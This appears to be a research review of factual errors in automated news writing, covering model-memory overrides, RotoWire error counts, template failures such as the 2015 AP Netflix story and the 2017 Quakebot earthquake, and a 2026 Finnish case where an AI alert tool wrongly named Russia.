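The judge's instructions give a score of 4 to a text with exactly one wrong relation or value, so a text that restores the true date of a battle might lose a single point. A penalty of 0.049 would then correspond to about one override in every 20 counterfactual inputs, or about one in 80 if each override lowered the score by the full four points. Both figures assume that overrides cause the whole penalty, so the real rate is probably lower. Kimi flagged a wrong name or value in only 0.7 per cent of the texts that the large models wrote about inputs they had labelled counterfactual.

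A low error rate across many facts can still be serious for a news service, because it writes about the same few changes repeatedly. An experiment that includes a new prime minister counts that fact once, but a newsroom may publish 200 stories in a month that mention the office. A model that replaces the new prime minister's name with the previous one's could do so in most of those stories, and this systematic error would barely change the average over all facts.

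Editors can also easily miss a model's override of the data. An editor may notice an invented name, but the previous prime minister's name is familiar and was correct until recently. The model may even have corrected a mistake in the data, as a human writer would want to do. An editor can't tell from the finished sentence alone whether the model corrected an error or used an outdated fact.

### Copying a fact and interpreting it

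Earlier question-answering studies seem to contradict each other, since some found that models stick to their memory and others that they follow the text. Sun, Bai and Dredze attribute much of this disagreement to differences in the task. They identified facts on which each model answered consistently, then gave it passages that agreed or disagreed with those answers. When the model only had to copy out the relevant sentence, a conflict made little difference. When it had to answer a multiple-choice question using the passage alone, every model did worse if the passage contradicted its memory. The score of GPT-5.2, the newest model tested, fell by about 31 percentage points when the contradiction was implausible.

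In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of five models followed the context in at least 94 per cent of cases when they had a single source and the prompt did not mention the competing fact.

A model writing from data can copy "27 points" from Ortiz's record, but it needs outside knowledge to call the result an upset or to describe her as a former Heron. The Czech and Slovak triples mostly required copying, which may be one reason the penalty was so small. The model's memory would probably have more influence on a longer report with background and interpretation, although none of these experiments tested that directly.

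Real changes in the news are also more plausible than a seventeenth-century battle taking place in 2013. In another test, Sun, Bai and Dredze told GPT-5.2 to ignore the passage and answer from memory. Its accuracy was 89.2 per cent when the passage agreed with its memory, 71.8 per cent when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7 per cent when the contradiction was plausible. This suggests that a model should accept a new prime minister more readily than an absurd date, although plausible contradictions had no clear advantage when the models had to follow the passage.

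Repeating the passage in the prompt made the models rely on it more, and worked about as well as adding an explanation. A developer could try repeating a match record in the same way. But the models also favoured whichever answer appeared most often, so repeating a record that contains an error would reinforce the error.

Some researchers have tried to suppress the parts of a network that seem to supply remembered facts. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites evidence that these parts can switch roles when the degree of conflict between the data and the model's memory changes slightly, which makes this repair unreliable. For a few critical fields, such as names or dates, a simpler option is to give the model a placeholder and have a program insert the real value afterwards, as a template system would. The model then can't override the value, but it also can't choose words that depend on it.

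### Summarising news from after the training data end

Context-memory conflicts arise even when researchers don't construct them, because facts change after a model is trained. In *Can LMs Generalize to Future Data?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested PEGASUS, then a leading summarisation model, whose training texts all dated from before 2020. They collected BBC and CNN articles from 2020 to 2022 about politicians and offices where the office-holder had changed since 2019.

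PEGASUS wrote that "Vice President Joe Biden has signed executive orders" in its summary of a 2021 article about President Biden. Its summary of a 2020 article that mentioned Boris Johnson had "Prime Minister David Cameron" defending the government's response to the coronavirus. The table shows the percentage of summaries with outdated statements like these.

| Model | BBC articles | CNN articles |
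|---|---|---|
| Transformer without general pre-training | 33.3 | 4.7 |
| PEGASUS | 39.8 | 3.9 |
| PEGASUS with CLIFF | 25.0 | 6.3 |
| PEGASUS with ENT | 44.4 | 3.9 |

The team chose articles likely to cause a conflict, so these rates do not apply to ordinary news. The gap between the two outlets comes largely from the training data. The BBC reference summaries often named people whom the article did not mention, which taught the models to supply names from elsewhere. Even the Transformer in the first row, which was trained only on the summarisation data, made outdated statements when summarising about a third of the BBC articles. "Prime Minister" came before "David Cameron" so often in that data that the model learned to follow the title with his name.

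CLIFF and ENT are training methods meant to make summaries more faithful. CLIFF trains a model to distinguish faithful summaries from unfaithful ones, and it helped on BBC articles but not on CNN articles. ENT encourages the model to copy names from the article. It did not help on either set, perhaps because it covers only named people and organisations, not phrases like "the prime minister". The CNN percentages are each based on only a few summaries, so the differences between them mean little.

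PEGASUS is a small, old model by current standards. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (Sun, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven later models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, on judging claims true or false when given evidence. Some of the claims were about events in 2024 and 2025, after the models' training data ended. The models generally accepted evidence about new or changed facts more readily than evidence against errors they had made with high confidence.

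The team used older claims from fact-checking collections to measure how hard those errors were to correct. It first asked each model for a verdict several times without evidence, and treated the model as confident if the verdict was always the same. Given accurate evidence, the models corrected only 25 to 44 per cent of their confident errors. DeepSeek-V3 corrected 41 per cent of its confident errors and 67 per cent of those where its verdict had varied. Models are likely to be confident in this way about an office-holder who served for many years.

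The same test shows why no single balance between relying on context and relying on memory suits every task. When Sun, Shang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3 doctored evidence against verdicts it had confidently got right, it kept the right verdict 72 per cent of the time. This resistance is useful in a fact-checker, but in a system meant to report the data it would make the text unfaithful.

Developers can't easily list which of a model's facts are outdated. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that a model can have several partial cut-off dates, because different stages of training add different material, and that the dates companies publish can differ from the measured ones by months or years. Smaller models were also more likely than larger ones to invent answers about recent events instead of declining to answer.

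### When old and new facts are both in the input

Web search gives a model newer facts, but often older ones too. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested search-equipped models on questions about fast-changing subjects. The best, GPT-5.4, got 70 per cent right. To find out why the two leading models failed, the researchers ran them again with only the documents that contained the answer, and then with the other search results added back. In the most common type of failure, a model answered correctly from the right documents alone but went wrong when misleading ones were present. This conflict is between documents in the context, so it can happen even when the model has learned nothing about the subject.

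Telling the model to trust the newest document is another shortcut. One of the team's examples concerns the record for Grammy Album of the Year wins, which two sound engineers once shared with four each. A newer page correctly says that Taylor Swift has the most wins among artists, but that answers a narrower question. Hu and colleagues found that nearly all the misleading documents in two earlier tests were older than the correct one, so a model could pass by choosing the document with the latest date.

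A match record can avoid this problem by containing only current values, each with its date, but a news article about a change usually has to mention both the old state and the new one. According to Sun, Bai and Dredze, Kortukov and colleagues found that models were more likely to keep a wrong remembered answer if it appeared anywhere in the text. Introducing Ortiz as "the former Herons star" therefore makes a model more likely to write that she still plays for the Herons.

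## Which errors recur in reports generated from long tables of numbers?

A system describing a record of five triples mostly has to put each fact into words. To report on a full basketball game, it must also choose among hundreds of facts, add and compare numbers, and judge whether a performance was good. Researchers have marked individual errors in many such reports, which shows where these steps go wrong.

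### What the RotoWire data contain

RotoWire pairs about 4,900 professionally written game reports with the statistics of each game. *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation* (Wiseman, Shieber and Rush, 2017) introduced it as a harder test than generating short descriptions, which neural networks were already doing well. Each game has 628 records, such as "Russell Westbrook, points, 50". Most come from the box score, a table with a row for each player and columns for statistics such as points, rebounds, assists and shots attempted. The rest cover the teams, including their points in each quarter and their wins and losses so far.

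The human reports average 337 words, so they leave out most of the records. They also add information. One report on a 2014 game between the Orlando Magic and the Detroit Pistons mentions that all five Orlando starters scored at least ten points, that Orlando had won three of its last four games, and that it would play the Los Angeles Clippers next. A program could work out the first fact from the box score by counting, but the other two require data about other games. A network trained on such reports learns to mention recent form, upcoming games and sold-out crowds whether or not it has the data.

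Wiseman and colleagues compared several neural networks with a simple template system. To measure accuracy, they trained another network to extract facts from each report and checked those facts against the records.

| Measure | Template system | Best neural system |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted facts that match the data | 99.3% | 71.8% |
| Matching facts per report | 49.6 | 12.8 |
| Share of the human report's facts included | 64.7% | 27.2% |
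| Share of its own facts that the human report also has | 18.5% | 22.2% |
| BLEU | 6.8 | 14.5 |

The neural system's prose was closer to the human reports, which gave it twice the BLEU score, but more than a quarter of its extracted facts were wrong.

The template system was less accurate than its score of 99.3 per cent. It ended every report by saying that one team would play the Dallas Mavericks at home next and that the other would travel to play the Bulls. These claims would nearly always be false, but the extraction network did not look for them because the records have no field for the next game. *Data-to-Text Generation with Content Selection and Planning* (2018) also reports a bug in the original dataset, since corrected, and another in the scoring code, so the exact scores need some caution and are not directly comparable with later results.

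### Six types of error

In *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, Thomson and Reiter (2020) had people who knew basketball mark every error in a report and assign it to one of six types. Most of the examples below come from their demonstration text about the Memphis Grizzlies and the Phoenix Suns, which combines output from several systems. The last comes from a later set of reports that Thomson and Reiter (2021) analysed in *Generation Challenges*.

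| Type | Generated wording | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Number | The Grizzlies outscored the Suns 59–42 in the first half | The Suns led 52–46 |
| Name | The game took place on Monday | It was on Wednesday (days count as names) |
| Word | Marc Gasol led the Grizzlies with 18 points | Mike Conley scored 24 |
| Context | Isaiah Thomas "added 15 points", straight after a sentence about the Grizzlies | He did score 15, but for the Suns |
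| Not checkable | Thomas is averaging 19 points "on the season so far" | Data sources don't give averages up to a particular game |
| Other | "run with the first-round win of the season" | It makes no sense |

The largest study to count these errors is Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan (2023), *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text*. It gives the average number of errors per report for three neural systems, published in 2017, 2019 and 2020, with 30 reports from each, and for 40 human-written reports from RotoWire.

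| Type | 2017 system | 2019 system | 2020 system | Human writers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 10.33 | 7.50 | 4.67 | 0.93 |
| Name | 6.50 | 5.67 | 5.53 | 0.25 |
| Word | 6.30 | 4.37 | 4.63 | 0.28 |
| Context | 0.17 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 0.10 |
| Not checkable | 1.03 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 3.25 |
| Other | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Total | 24.33 | 18.80 | 16.83 | 4.83 |

In 2020, Thomson and Reiter estimated that published sports stories would need to average fewer than one error each, and preferably about 0.1. All three systems averaged far more. Number errors more than halved between the 2017 and 2020 systems, but name and word errors fell much less, and context errors rose.

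Most of the errors that annotators marked in the human-written reports were statements they couldn't check, probably because the writers had first-hand information. Excluding those, the human reports averaged 1.58 errors each. Some were slips, such as giving 43 minutes for a player who was on court for 34.

The annotators marked statements that were false in the real world, so unsupported guesses that happened to be right did not count as errors. A count of all statements unsupported by the input data would probably be higher.

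The last sentence of a report was especially unreliable. In 60 generated reports, Thomson and Reiter found 162 wrong team names and 128 wrong days of the week. Many were in closing sentences about the next game. The systems had no data on that game, so the opponent and day they generated were usually wrong. A developer can fix this systematic error by supplying the fixture list or by removing such sentences from the training texts.

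### Words that need a calculation

A basketball player has a "double-double" after reaching ten or more in exactly two of five categories: points, rebounds, assists, steals and blocks. Reaching ten in three categories is a "triple-double". If Lena Ortiz has 27 points, 10 rebounds and 9 assists, she has a double-double, but with one more assist she would have a triple-double. The rule can be written in one line of code, yet the 60 reports contained 23 mistakes with "double-double".

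The box score has no column for whether a player had a double-double, so the network has to learn from examples that the term depends on five numbers and a threshold. It may instead learn a shortcut, such as using the term after any large number of rebounds.

Other common words also depend on something that is not in any single cell.

| Wording | Calculation | What else the system needs |
|---|---|---|
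| "narrowly beat" | Subtract one score from the other | A cut-off for a narrow win |
| "had a double-double" | Count the categories with ten or more | The definition |
| "led the Herons" | Compare a player with all her team-mates | A decision on which statistics matter |
| "bounced back" | Compare this result with the last one | The previous game's result |

The Herons' 98–91 win is narrow if the cut-off is ten points but not if it is five. The record contains only one game, so no calculation can show whether the Herons bounced back.

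The word "led" was wrong 40 times in the 60 reports. Its meaning is partly a matter of opinion. If one player has 25 points and nothing else, and a teammate has 22 points, 10 assists and 10 rebounds, a writer could say that either led the team. But in most of the cases that the annotators marked, they all agreed that the word was wrong.

### Why the same mistakes recur

The first difficulty is choosing the right cell. Wiseman and colleagues gave their networks a way to copy values straight from the records. In simplified form, the probability of the next word is

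p(word) = p(copy) × p(word | copy) + p(write) × p(word | write)

where "copy" means taking a value from the data and "write" means choosing a word from the vocabulary. Copying guarantees that a number occurs somewhere in the record, but not that it belongs to the right player. Training gives the network little help with this, because the same number often occurs in several cells. If Ortiz has 10 rebounds and 10 assists, a "10" in the reference text could have come from either.

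Small error rates also add up over a long report. If reports make 40 claims each, and every claim has an independent 95 per cent chance of being right, they will contain two errors on average, and only 13 per cent of them will have none.

Sums are another source of error. Human writers often mention the half-time score, but the records list scores by quarter, not by half, so it has to be calculated by addition. A network can imitate the human writers by putting two plausible numbers after "in the first half" without adding anything. Thomson and Reiter found both copying errors and calculation errors to be common, but did not count them separately.

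Some errors seem to occur because the network completes a stock phrase regardless of the data. For a game in Salt Lake City between the Utah Jazz and the Houston Rockets, one of the 2017 networks generated the claim that "the Rockets were able to out-rebound the Rockets 49–49" and that this helped them win in front of their home crowd. Houston was the visiting team and lost. Wiseman and colleagues suggest that the network generated the reference to the home crowd because it was a likely continuation.

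This can also happen with tables unrelated to sport. Thomson and colleagues give an example in which production of a tank destroyer was 50 in October 1944, 93 in November and 44 in December. The generated sentence claimed that production "increased" to 50, 93 and then 96. A similar error in a company's monthly sales figures, which have the same form, would report a sharp fall as growth.

Stock phrases are most likely to be wrong when a value is extreme or a situation is rare. One system's German report on the New York Knicks correctly gave their record as 5 wins and 31 losses, then stated that the team had won its last five games and was still fighting for first place. Another report, on the first baseball game of a season, credited one player with his second, third and fourth home runs "of the season" in different sentences. These phrases would suit an ordinary team in the middle of a season,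 but two examples don't prove that the unusual inputs caused the errors.

RotoWire's test set is a poor guide to performance on new games because some of its games also appear in the training or validation data, and a network may have memorised them. Thomson and colleagues excluded these games before choosing reports to annotate, so the error counts above don't have this problem. SportSett, an extended version of the dataset with a data card by Thomson and Upadhyay, links games to one another and describes each in more detail. A program can use these links to look up a team's previous result before it writes that the team "bounced back".

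### Large language models and play-by-play data

Large language models write much better prose than the RotoWire networks, but they make many of the same mistakes. In *Input Matters*, Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter (2025) gave Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B the play-by-play logs of 30 NBA games. Each log lists more than 450 events in order, including every shot, foul and rebound. Both models are from 2024 and well behind the current ones, but they were released before the games took place, so they could not have memorised the results.

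The team supplied each log in three formats: the original text, with entries like "L. James makes 3-pt jump shot from 25 ft"; a table with separate columns for the player, action, distance and score; and JSON, which labels every value with its field name. The annotators found 3,312 errors in 180 summaries.

| Format | Approximate input length | Llama, errors per 100 words | Qwen, errors per 100 words |
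|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 13,000 tokens | 7.05 | 6.04 |
| Table | 28,000 tokens | 3.20 | 2.92 |
| JSON | 70,000–80,000 tokens | 2.17 | 2.14 |

The longest input produced the fewest errors, so length alone doesn't make a table hard to summarise. However, some of the improvement probably came from players' full names rather than the layout, because the original logs gave initials while the other two formats gave full names. When given the original logs, Qwen mentioned Frank Ntilikina and Christian Wood, who played for neither team.

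Even with JSON, these rates mean about nine errors in an average-length Llama summary and eleven in a Qwen summary. The earlier networks made 17 to 24 errors in shorter reports, but the comparison is only rough because the networks worked from different data and the 2025 study counted unsupported opinions such as "pivotal moment" as a separate type.

Many of the errors still involved calculation. Qwen called LeBron James's triple-double a double-double. Llama described a run in which the Rockets outscored their opponents 10–0, when the real figures for that period were 6 and 7. The prompt told the models not to calculate individual players' points, but Llama did. Llama made about twice as many number errors per 100 words as Qwen, but it also used about twice as many figures to describe each quarter, so its higher error rate doesn't show that it was more likely to get a given figure wrong.

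Both models' errors sometimes favoured famous players. In one passage, the models credited James with baskets that his less well-known team-mate Dalton Knecht had scored. This error resembles the way frequent names displace rarer ones, but Sundararajan and colleagues saw it only occasionally and did not test what caused it.

JSON input did not prevent errors in comparing numbers. Qwen, given a JSON log of a game, wrote that a Lakers three-point shot had tied the score when it had not, even though the log gave both teams' totals after every play.

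### Claims about "all", "most" and "no"

Reports on long tables often describe many rows at once, as in "most of the Herons' starters scored at least ten points". Such a claim relates two sets. Let R be the rows it is about (the five starters) and S the rows with the stated property (players with at least ten points). Then:

| Claim | True if |
|---|---|
| All R are S | Every member of R is in S |
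| Most R are S | \|R ∩ S\| > ½ \|R\| |
| Some R are S | At least one member of R is in S |
| No R are S | No member of R is in S |

Here |R| is the number of rows in R, and R ∩ S is the set of rows in both R and S. The claim that most of the five starters reached ten points is true if three did but false if only two did, although every name and number in the report may still be right. "Few" has no agreed cut-off, so a developer has to choose one before a program can check it.

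Eida, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *From Tables to Quantified Statements*, tested how well four open-weight models make such claims. They had GPT-5.5 invent 100 tables on subjects such as health care, household finance and sport, each with 15 rows. Each model wrote 20 statements about a table, then wrote a Python program to check them while seeing only the statements and the column names, not the values. The team ran each program on the table and had people check the statements for 30 tables per model.

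| Model | True according to the program | True according to people | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 56.3% | 79.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 68.3% | 75.3% | 91.7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 89.0% | 92.3% | 96.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 94.3% | 96.5% | 97.5% |

Nearly all the statements, even those by the smallest model, referred only to columns and values that were in the table. The smallest model's errors were mainly logical. The best model still made an average of 0.7 false statements per table, and a 15-row table is very short compared with a box score or a play-by-play log.

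The checking programs also made errors. In 172 of their 211 disagreements with people, they rejected a statement that people judged true. Some programs treated "most" as "all", so they rejected a statement if there was a single exception. Each model checked its own statements, so a weak model's score reflects bad checking as well as bad writing. Some models did not produce usable output for all 100 tables; GPT-OSS 20B completed only 78.

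A correct checking program can also pass a misleading claim. "All the Herons who fouled out scored at least 20 points" is true in formal logic if nobody fouled out, because there is no counterexample. A developer can prevent this by requiring the group the claim describes to contain at least one row, or more if the claim is supposed to describe a pattern.

### Computing the facts before writing

Instead of checking a model's calculations afterwards, a developer can have code do them first. The program reads the record, works out the facts that a report is likely to need, and adds them to the input as labelled fields. For the Herons' game, the new fields might look like this:

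| Computed field | Value |
|---|---|
| Winner | Harwick Herons |
| Margin | 7 points |
| Suggested verb | "beat" ("narrowly beat" up to 5 points, "thrashed" above 25) |
| Herons' top scorer | Lena Ortiz |
| Herons' previous result | Not available |

The model then only has to copy "beat", and it can use the last field to avoid writing "bounced back". The same approach suits weather forecasts, where code could group the readings by day and find each day's highest temperature, and earnings reports, where it could calculate the change from the previous year.

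The closest measurement comes from Sundararajan and colleagues, whose code split each play into separate JSON fields. This cut the error rate by 69 per cent for Llama and 65 per cent for Qwen, compared with the original text. But the code mostly separated facts that the log already contained, and left the model to work out half-time scores, scoring runs and triple-doubles. The experiment therefore shows that preparing the data helps, but not how much computing these facts would add. To measure that, researchers would have to give the same model the same games with and without the computed fields.

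Some errors would remain, because the model could still attach a correct number to the wrong player, or calculate something that the code had not supplied, as Llama did despite its instructions. A bug in the code would put the same false fact into every report it affected. Thomson and colleagues point out that factual errors in rule-based systems come from bugs or bad source data.

The developer also has to decide in advance which facts matter. If the code calculates the score for each half from the four quarters but has no field for overtime, the halves of an overtime game will not add up to the final score, and the model will have to infer the reason for the difference.

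## How do template-based news systems fail on unusual inputs?

All the text in a template system depends on code that works out facts in advance, and that code handles only the cases its author foresaw. Suppose the basketball league records a forfeit as a 2–0 win for the team that turned up. If the Foxes' bus breaks down and they miss a game against the Herons, the program receives a record with 2 points for the Herons and 0 for the Foxes.

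| Step | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read the record | Take each team's score from its field | Herons 2, Foxes 0 |
| Find the winner | Choose the team with the higher score | Herons |
| Calculate the margin | Subtract the lower score from the higher | 2 points |
| Choose the verb | Use "narrowly beat" up to 5 points | "narrowly beat" |
| Fill the slots | Insert the names, verb and score | "The Harwick Herons narrowly beat the Dunmore Foxes 2–0" |

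Every rule worked as written, and the program produced a readable sentence about a basketball game that nobody played. A basketball fan would know that 2–0 can't be a real result, but the program has no rule for what a normal score looks like.

Nieman Lab's *We reached the boundaries of automation faster than expected* (2017) describes a project that published 21,928 automated articles on election forecasts. It distinguishes between values copied from the data and values calculated from the data. The score in the forfeit report is copied, so a reader can at least see that it is odd. A calculated value can hide the unusual number it was based on, as happened with Netflix.

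### Netflix's stock split

In June 2015, Netflix (2015) announced a seven-for-one stock split that would give shareholders six more shares for each one they held. Trading at the new price would begin on 15 July. A split lowers the share price without changing the value of anyone's holding. According to Business Insider's *Humans*, the price was around $700 on the Tuesday and closer to $98 on the Wednesday.

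When Netflix published its quarterly results that Wednesday, the Associated Press ran an automated story headlined "Netflix earnings miss Wall Street forecasts", as Fusion's *Did a robot reporter screw up the AP's Netflix earnings story?* reported the same day. The story compared earnings of 6 cents a share with a forecast of 32 cents, but the earnings were per new share and the forecast was per old share. Each old share had become seven new ones, so the forecast was equivalent to less than 5 cents per new share, and Netflix had beaten it. Fortune (2015) gives a lower forecast of 28 cents per old share, which Netflix also beat.

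The AP story also claimed that "Netflix shares have decreased 71% since the beginning of the year". If a price really changes by a fraction g, and each old share becomes n new ones, a program that ignores the split will report a change of

(1 + g) / n − 1

A reported fall of 71 per cent after a seven-for-one split means that the split-adjusted price rose by about 103 per cent (g ≈ 1.03). This is consistent with the Nieman Reports statement that the price had more than doubled.

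The figures came from Zacks Investment Research, whose analysts compile them from company filings, share prices and press releases. The data had not been adjusted for the split, and the template compared prices and earnings figures as if they were always in the same unit. The data must have been adjusted correctly in other cases. Apple split its stock seven for one in June 2014, and an automated AP story from January 2015, reprinted in Columbia Journalism Review's *Guide to Automated Journalism* (2016), gave its shares a 12-month rise of 39 per cent. Without an adjustment, the story would have reported a fall of about 80 per cent. The Netflix error may therefore have been due to timing, because Netflix published its results on the first day of trading at the new price.

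Other outlets correctly reported that Netflix had beaten the forecasts, and its shares rose more than 10 per cent after hours. Fusion and Business Insider both credit a Twitter user, @nycsouthpaw, with the tip. AP corrected the story, but uncorrected copies stayed online because other publishers had already taken the original version. The published accounts describe no change to the software, which had no warning for anomalous values.

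Patterson, who prepared the system for AP, blamed the data, while Columbia Journalism Review blamed the algorithm for failing to recognise the split. Either the data provider or the software developer could have prevented the error, but a rule in the program to check for recent splits would also protect AP the next time the provider misses one.

People can get a split wrong too. Liedtke's *Correction* amended another AP story from the same day, which had wrongly dated the split to the previous week. That mistake was much less serious, because the story did report the split.

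Mergers and "non-GAAP" figures, which depart from standard American accounting rules, also commonly cause problems in AP's automated stories, according to IR Impact. The risk is similar because two earnings figures can have the same label but cover different businesses or leave out different costs.

### The 1925 Santa Barbara earthquake

The *Los Angeles Times* has a program called Quakebot that turns email alerts from the US Geological Survey (USGS) into short earthquake reports. On 21 June 2017, it produced a report about a magnitude 6.8 earthquake near Santa Barbara, California, that had happened on 29 June 1925.

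According to Anchorage Daily News' *A massive earthquake was reported in California on Wednesday — by mistake* (2017), researchers at the California Institute of Technology had been correcting the earthquake's location in the historical record, which was about six miles off. The USGS's notification software misread the date of the revised record, changed the year to 2025, and sent an alert at 4:49 p.m., according to the agency's *Errata for Latest Earthquakes*.

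The newspaper published its report at 4:52, along with a tweet about a 6.8 earthquake in Isla Vista, near Santa Barbara. Quakebot was evidently built to treat every alert as a report of an earthquake that had just happened. The date in the email was eight years in the future, so comparing it with the computer's clock would have exposed the error. According to the BBC's *California earthquake alarm sounded*, few other news organisations reacted to the alert, because they had that date to warn them.

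Reporters soon wondered why nobody in California was tweeting about such a strong earthquake. The newspaper's log, reproduced by iMediaEthics, lists a first correction at 4:55, although the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Twitter, newsrooms quiver over false alarm about massive Calif. quake* (2017) puts the retraction 20 minutes after publication. The newspaper deleted the tweet. A USGS official told iMediaEthics that the agency had fixed the fault and now required a person to confirm such alerts. The newspaper explained the USGS error in its updates but mentioned no change to Quakebot.

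It is unclear whether an editor saw the report before it was published. A spokesperson for the newspaper said that an editor reviewed every Quakebot post, but Anchorage Daily News describes this one as published automatically. An older rule might explain the difference. In Business Insider's *How An LA Times Reporter Got An Algorithm To Write Articles*, Quakebot's developer, Ken Schwencke, said that reports of Los Angeles earthquakes of magnitude 6.0 went live automatically, while smaller ones went to the copy desk. It is unconfirmed whether this rule still applied in 2017 or covered Santa Barbara.

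Human review had already failed to stop false stories in May 2015. Waves from large earthquakes off Alaska and Japan reached sensors in northern California, and the detection software mistook them for three local earthquakes. Quakebot wrote a story about each, and Columbia Journalism Review reports that an editor trusted the program and published them. USGS seismologists quickly deleted the false events, but a software fault stopped the deletion notices from reaching email subscribers.

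USGS lists similar phantom earthquakes in 2012 and 2020, so this is a systematic error in the source data. The software can register a large, distant earthquake as one or more smaller ones nearby. Schwencke told Slate (2014) that false USGS alerts sometimes produced reports.

### LedeAI's missing mascots

In August 2023, the American newspaper chain Gannett was using a service called LedeAI to generate short reports from high-school sports results. One report in its Ohio paper, the *Columbus Dispatch*, covered a 2–1 soccer win by Worthington Christian over Westerville North. The published text had the label `[[WINNING_TEAM_MASCOT]]` where the winners' nickname should have been, and a matching label for the losing team.

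The likely cause is that the data had no mascot for either school and the template was written as if there would always be one. The leftover labels show that at least part of the text came from a template, but they don't show how LedeAI produced the rest.

Other reports repeated odd phrases, such as "a close encounter of the athletic kind". An editor who read only one report might have let the phrase through, but it looked ridiculous when it appeared in game after game. Readers mocked the stories on social media, the papers corrected them, and Gannett paused its use of the service.

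The missing mascots did little harm because anyone could see that the sentence was broken, but the Netflix and earthquake stories read normally, which made them more dangerous.

### Faults in rules and faults in learned systems

A developer who has the code and the input can trace a template's error to the line that caused it. In the forfeit example, running the record again produces the same false sentence, and adding one rule for forfeits corrects every later report. Without the input, even the publisher may not know the cause. On the day of the Netflix story, AP's Lou Ferrara told Fusion that the source of the error wasn't yet known.

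A neural network could produce the same false sentence because of a shortcut, a misleading reference text or a memorised example, and the developer has to change inputs or retrain the network to find out which. The fix may also be only partial, as it was when Chai and colleagues balanced their headline data.

A learned system could fail on the same inputs for the same reason. The Netflix and earthquake stories accurately reported their data, so a network trained to be perfectly faithful to its input would have reproduced both errors. A large language model might have flagged an earthquake dated 2025, but in the tests with false facts about Czech and Slovak subjects, models rarely overrode their input.

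A learned system might have made a worse error when the mascot was missing. A network trained on reports that always name the mascot could invent one, and the fluent result would be harder to notice than a label in brackets. Readers can't tell from the wording whether the input was normal, because both kinds of system produce equally smooth sentences from good and bad data.

### Range checks, holding rules and alerts

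A range check compares a value with limits that a developer has set. A holding rule delays the story when a value falls outside those limits, and an alert prompts an editor to review the story. The table shows which errors some simple checks would probably have stopped. The limits in the table are only examples.

| Check | Netflix | 1925 earthquake | 2015 false earthquakes | Missing mascots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
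| Search the text for unfilled slots | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Reject earthquakes dated in the future or over an hour ago | Missed | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Hold price changes above 50 per cent and earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more | Caught | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Compare the main facts with an independent source | Caught | Caught | Caught | Missed |

Range checks work best on extreme errors. Suppose a company's shares rise 40 per cent and it then splits its stock two for one. A program that ignores the split will report a fall of 30 per cent, which a check that flags only changes above 50 per cent would miss. Checking for any split since the earlier price would catch both this error and the Netflix one.

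Rules that hold stories back also delay true ones, and a real magnitude 6.8 earthquake is the kind of news readers need fastest. USGS describes the same trade-off in its own alerts, where stricter quality standards would block legitimate information.

Automatically checking data against a second source can be quicker than waiting for an editor. Columbia Journalism Review suggests using the number of tweets that mention an earthquake. USGS counted zero tweets per minute for the false earthquakes of 2015 and 56 per minute for the real one off Japan. When an earthquake hit California's Napa Valley in 2014, the first tweets came minutes before the official alerts. This check would be less useful in sparsely populated places, where a real earthquake might also produce no tweets.

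AP chooses which automated stories people check partly by company. In 2015, its staff always added reporting to stories about 80 companies, and editors reviewed those about another 220. This protects the stories with the most readers, but a story about an unusual event at a small company can still be published without review. Holding stories whose figures fall outside set limits would send these cases to editors. If 2 per cent of 4,700 stories a quarter were held, editors would have 94 to check, or one or two each working day.

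The alert should give the reason for the hold, for example "share price down 71 per cent: check for a stock split". A general request to review the story may not be enough, since the editor approved the stories about the false earthquakes.

### Do automated stories contain fewer errors than human ones?

Ferrara told Columbia Journalism Review that automation had cut the error rate in AP's earnings stories from about 7 per cent to about 1 per cent, mostly by eliminating typing errors and transposed digits. Patterson told Nieman Reports that the rate had fallen but declined to give exact figures. She said that only two published errors had been traced to the algorithm, and AP attributed the rest to faulty data. This distinction helps developers decide what to repair, but readers are misinformed in either case, as with the report that Netflix shares had collapsed.

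A lower error rate can still mean more faulty stories. Seven per cent of the roughly 300 stories AP wrote by hand each quarter would be 21, while 1 per cent of the 3,500 automated stories in 2015 would be 35.

These figures are too unreliable to show that automated stories are more accurate. AP published no method for the 7 and 1 per cent error rates, so it is unclear what counted as an error or how anyone looked for errors. Automation also added thousands of stories about smaller companies, so the two rates may come from very different material. Columbia Journalism Review found thousands of results in a web search for corrections to Automated Insights stories, most for minor mistakes such as a company's location. The number of results doesn't give an error rate either, because many sites can republish the same correction.

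In a fair comparison, independent reviewers would check human and automated stories about the same companies against the original filings. They would also need a separate sample of splits, mergers and other unusual events, since a random sample might contain hardly any.

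## How do the errors appear in news written or summarised by language models?

Two drones crashed near Kouvola in south-eastern Finland on 29 March 2026. The defence ministry issued a press release about a suspected territorial violation (Blackburn and Fouda, *Kyiv apologises to Helsinki after two Ukrainian drones crash in Finland*, 2026). The release did not mention Russia, but two leading Finnish newspapers, *Helsingin Sanomat* and *Ilta-Sanomat*, reported that the drones were Russian. Investigators identified at least one of them as Ukrainian, and Ukraine apologised the next day.

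### How Russia got into the drone story

The claim came from an AI tool used by both papers, which belong to the Sanoma group. Johanna Lahti, editor-in-chief of *Ilta-Sanomat*, said in a statement reproduced by the Finnish technology site io-tech that the tool goes through the many press releases and emails the newsroom receives and posts alerts to an internal channel. In its alert about the drones, the tool named Russia.

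Erja Yläjärvi, her counterpart at *Helsingin Sanomat*, said nobody there had checked the release before publication, although the paper's guidelines require it. She called this a human error in a fast-moving situation and accepted responsibility. According to MTV Uutiset, a Finnish news service, the false claim was on the paper's site for three minutes.

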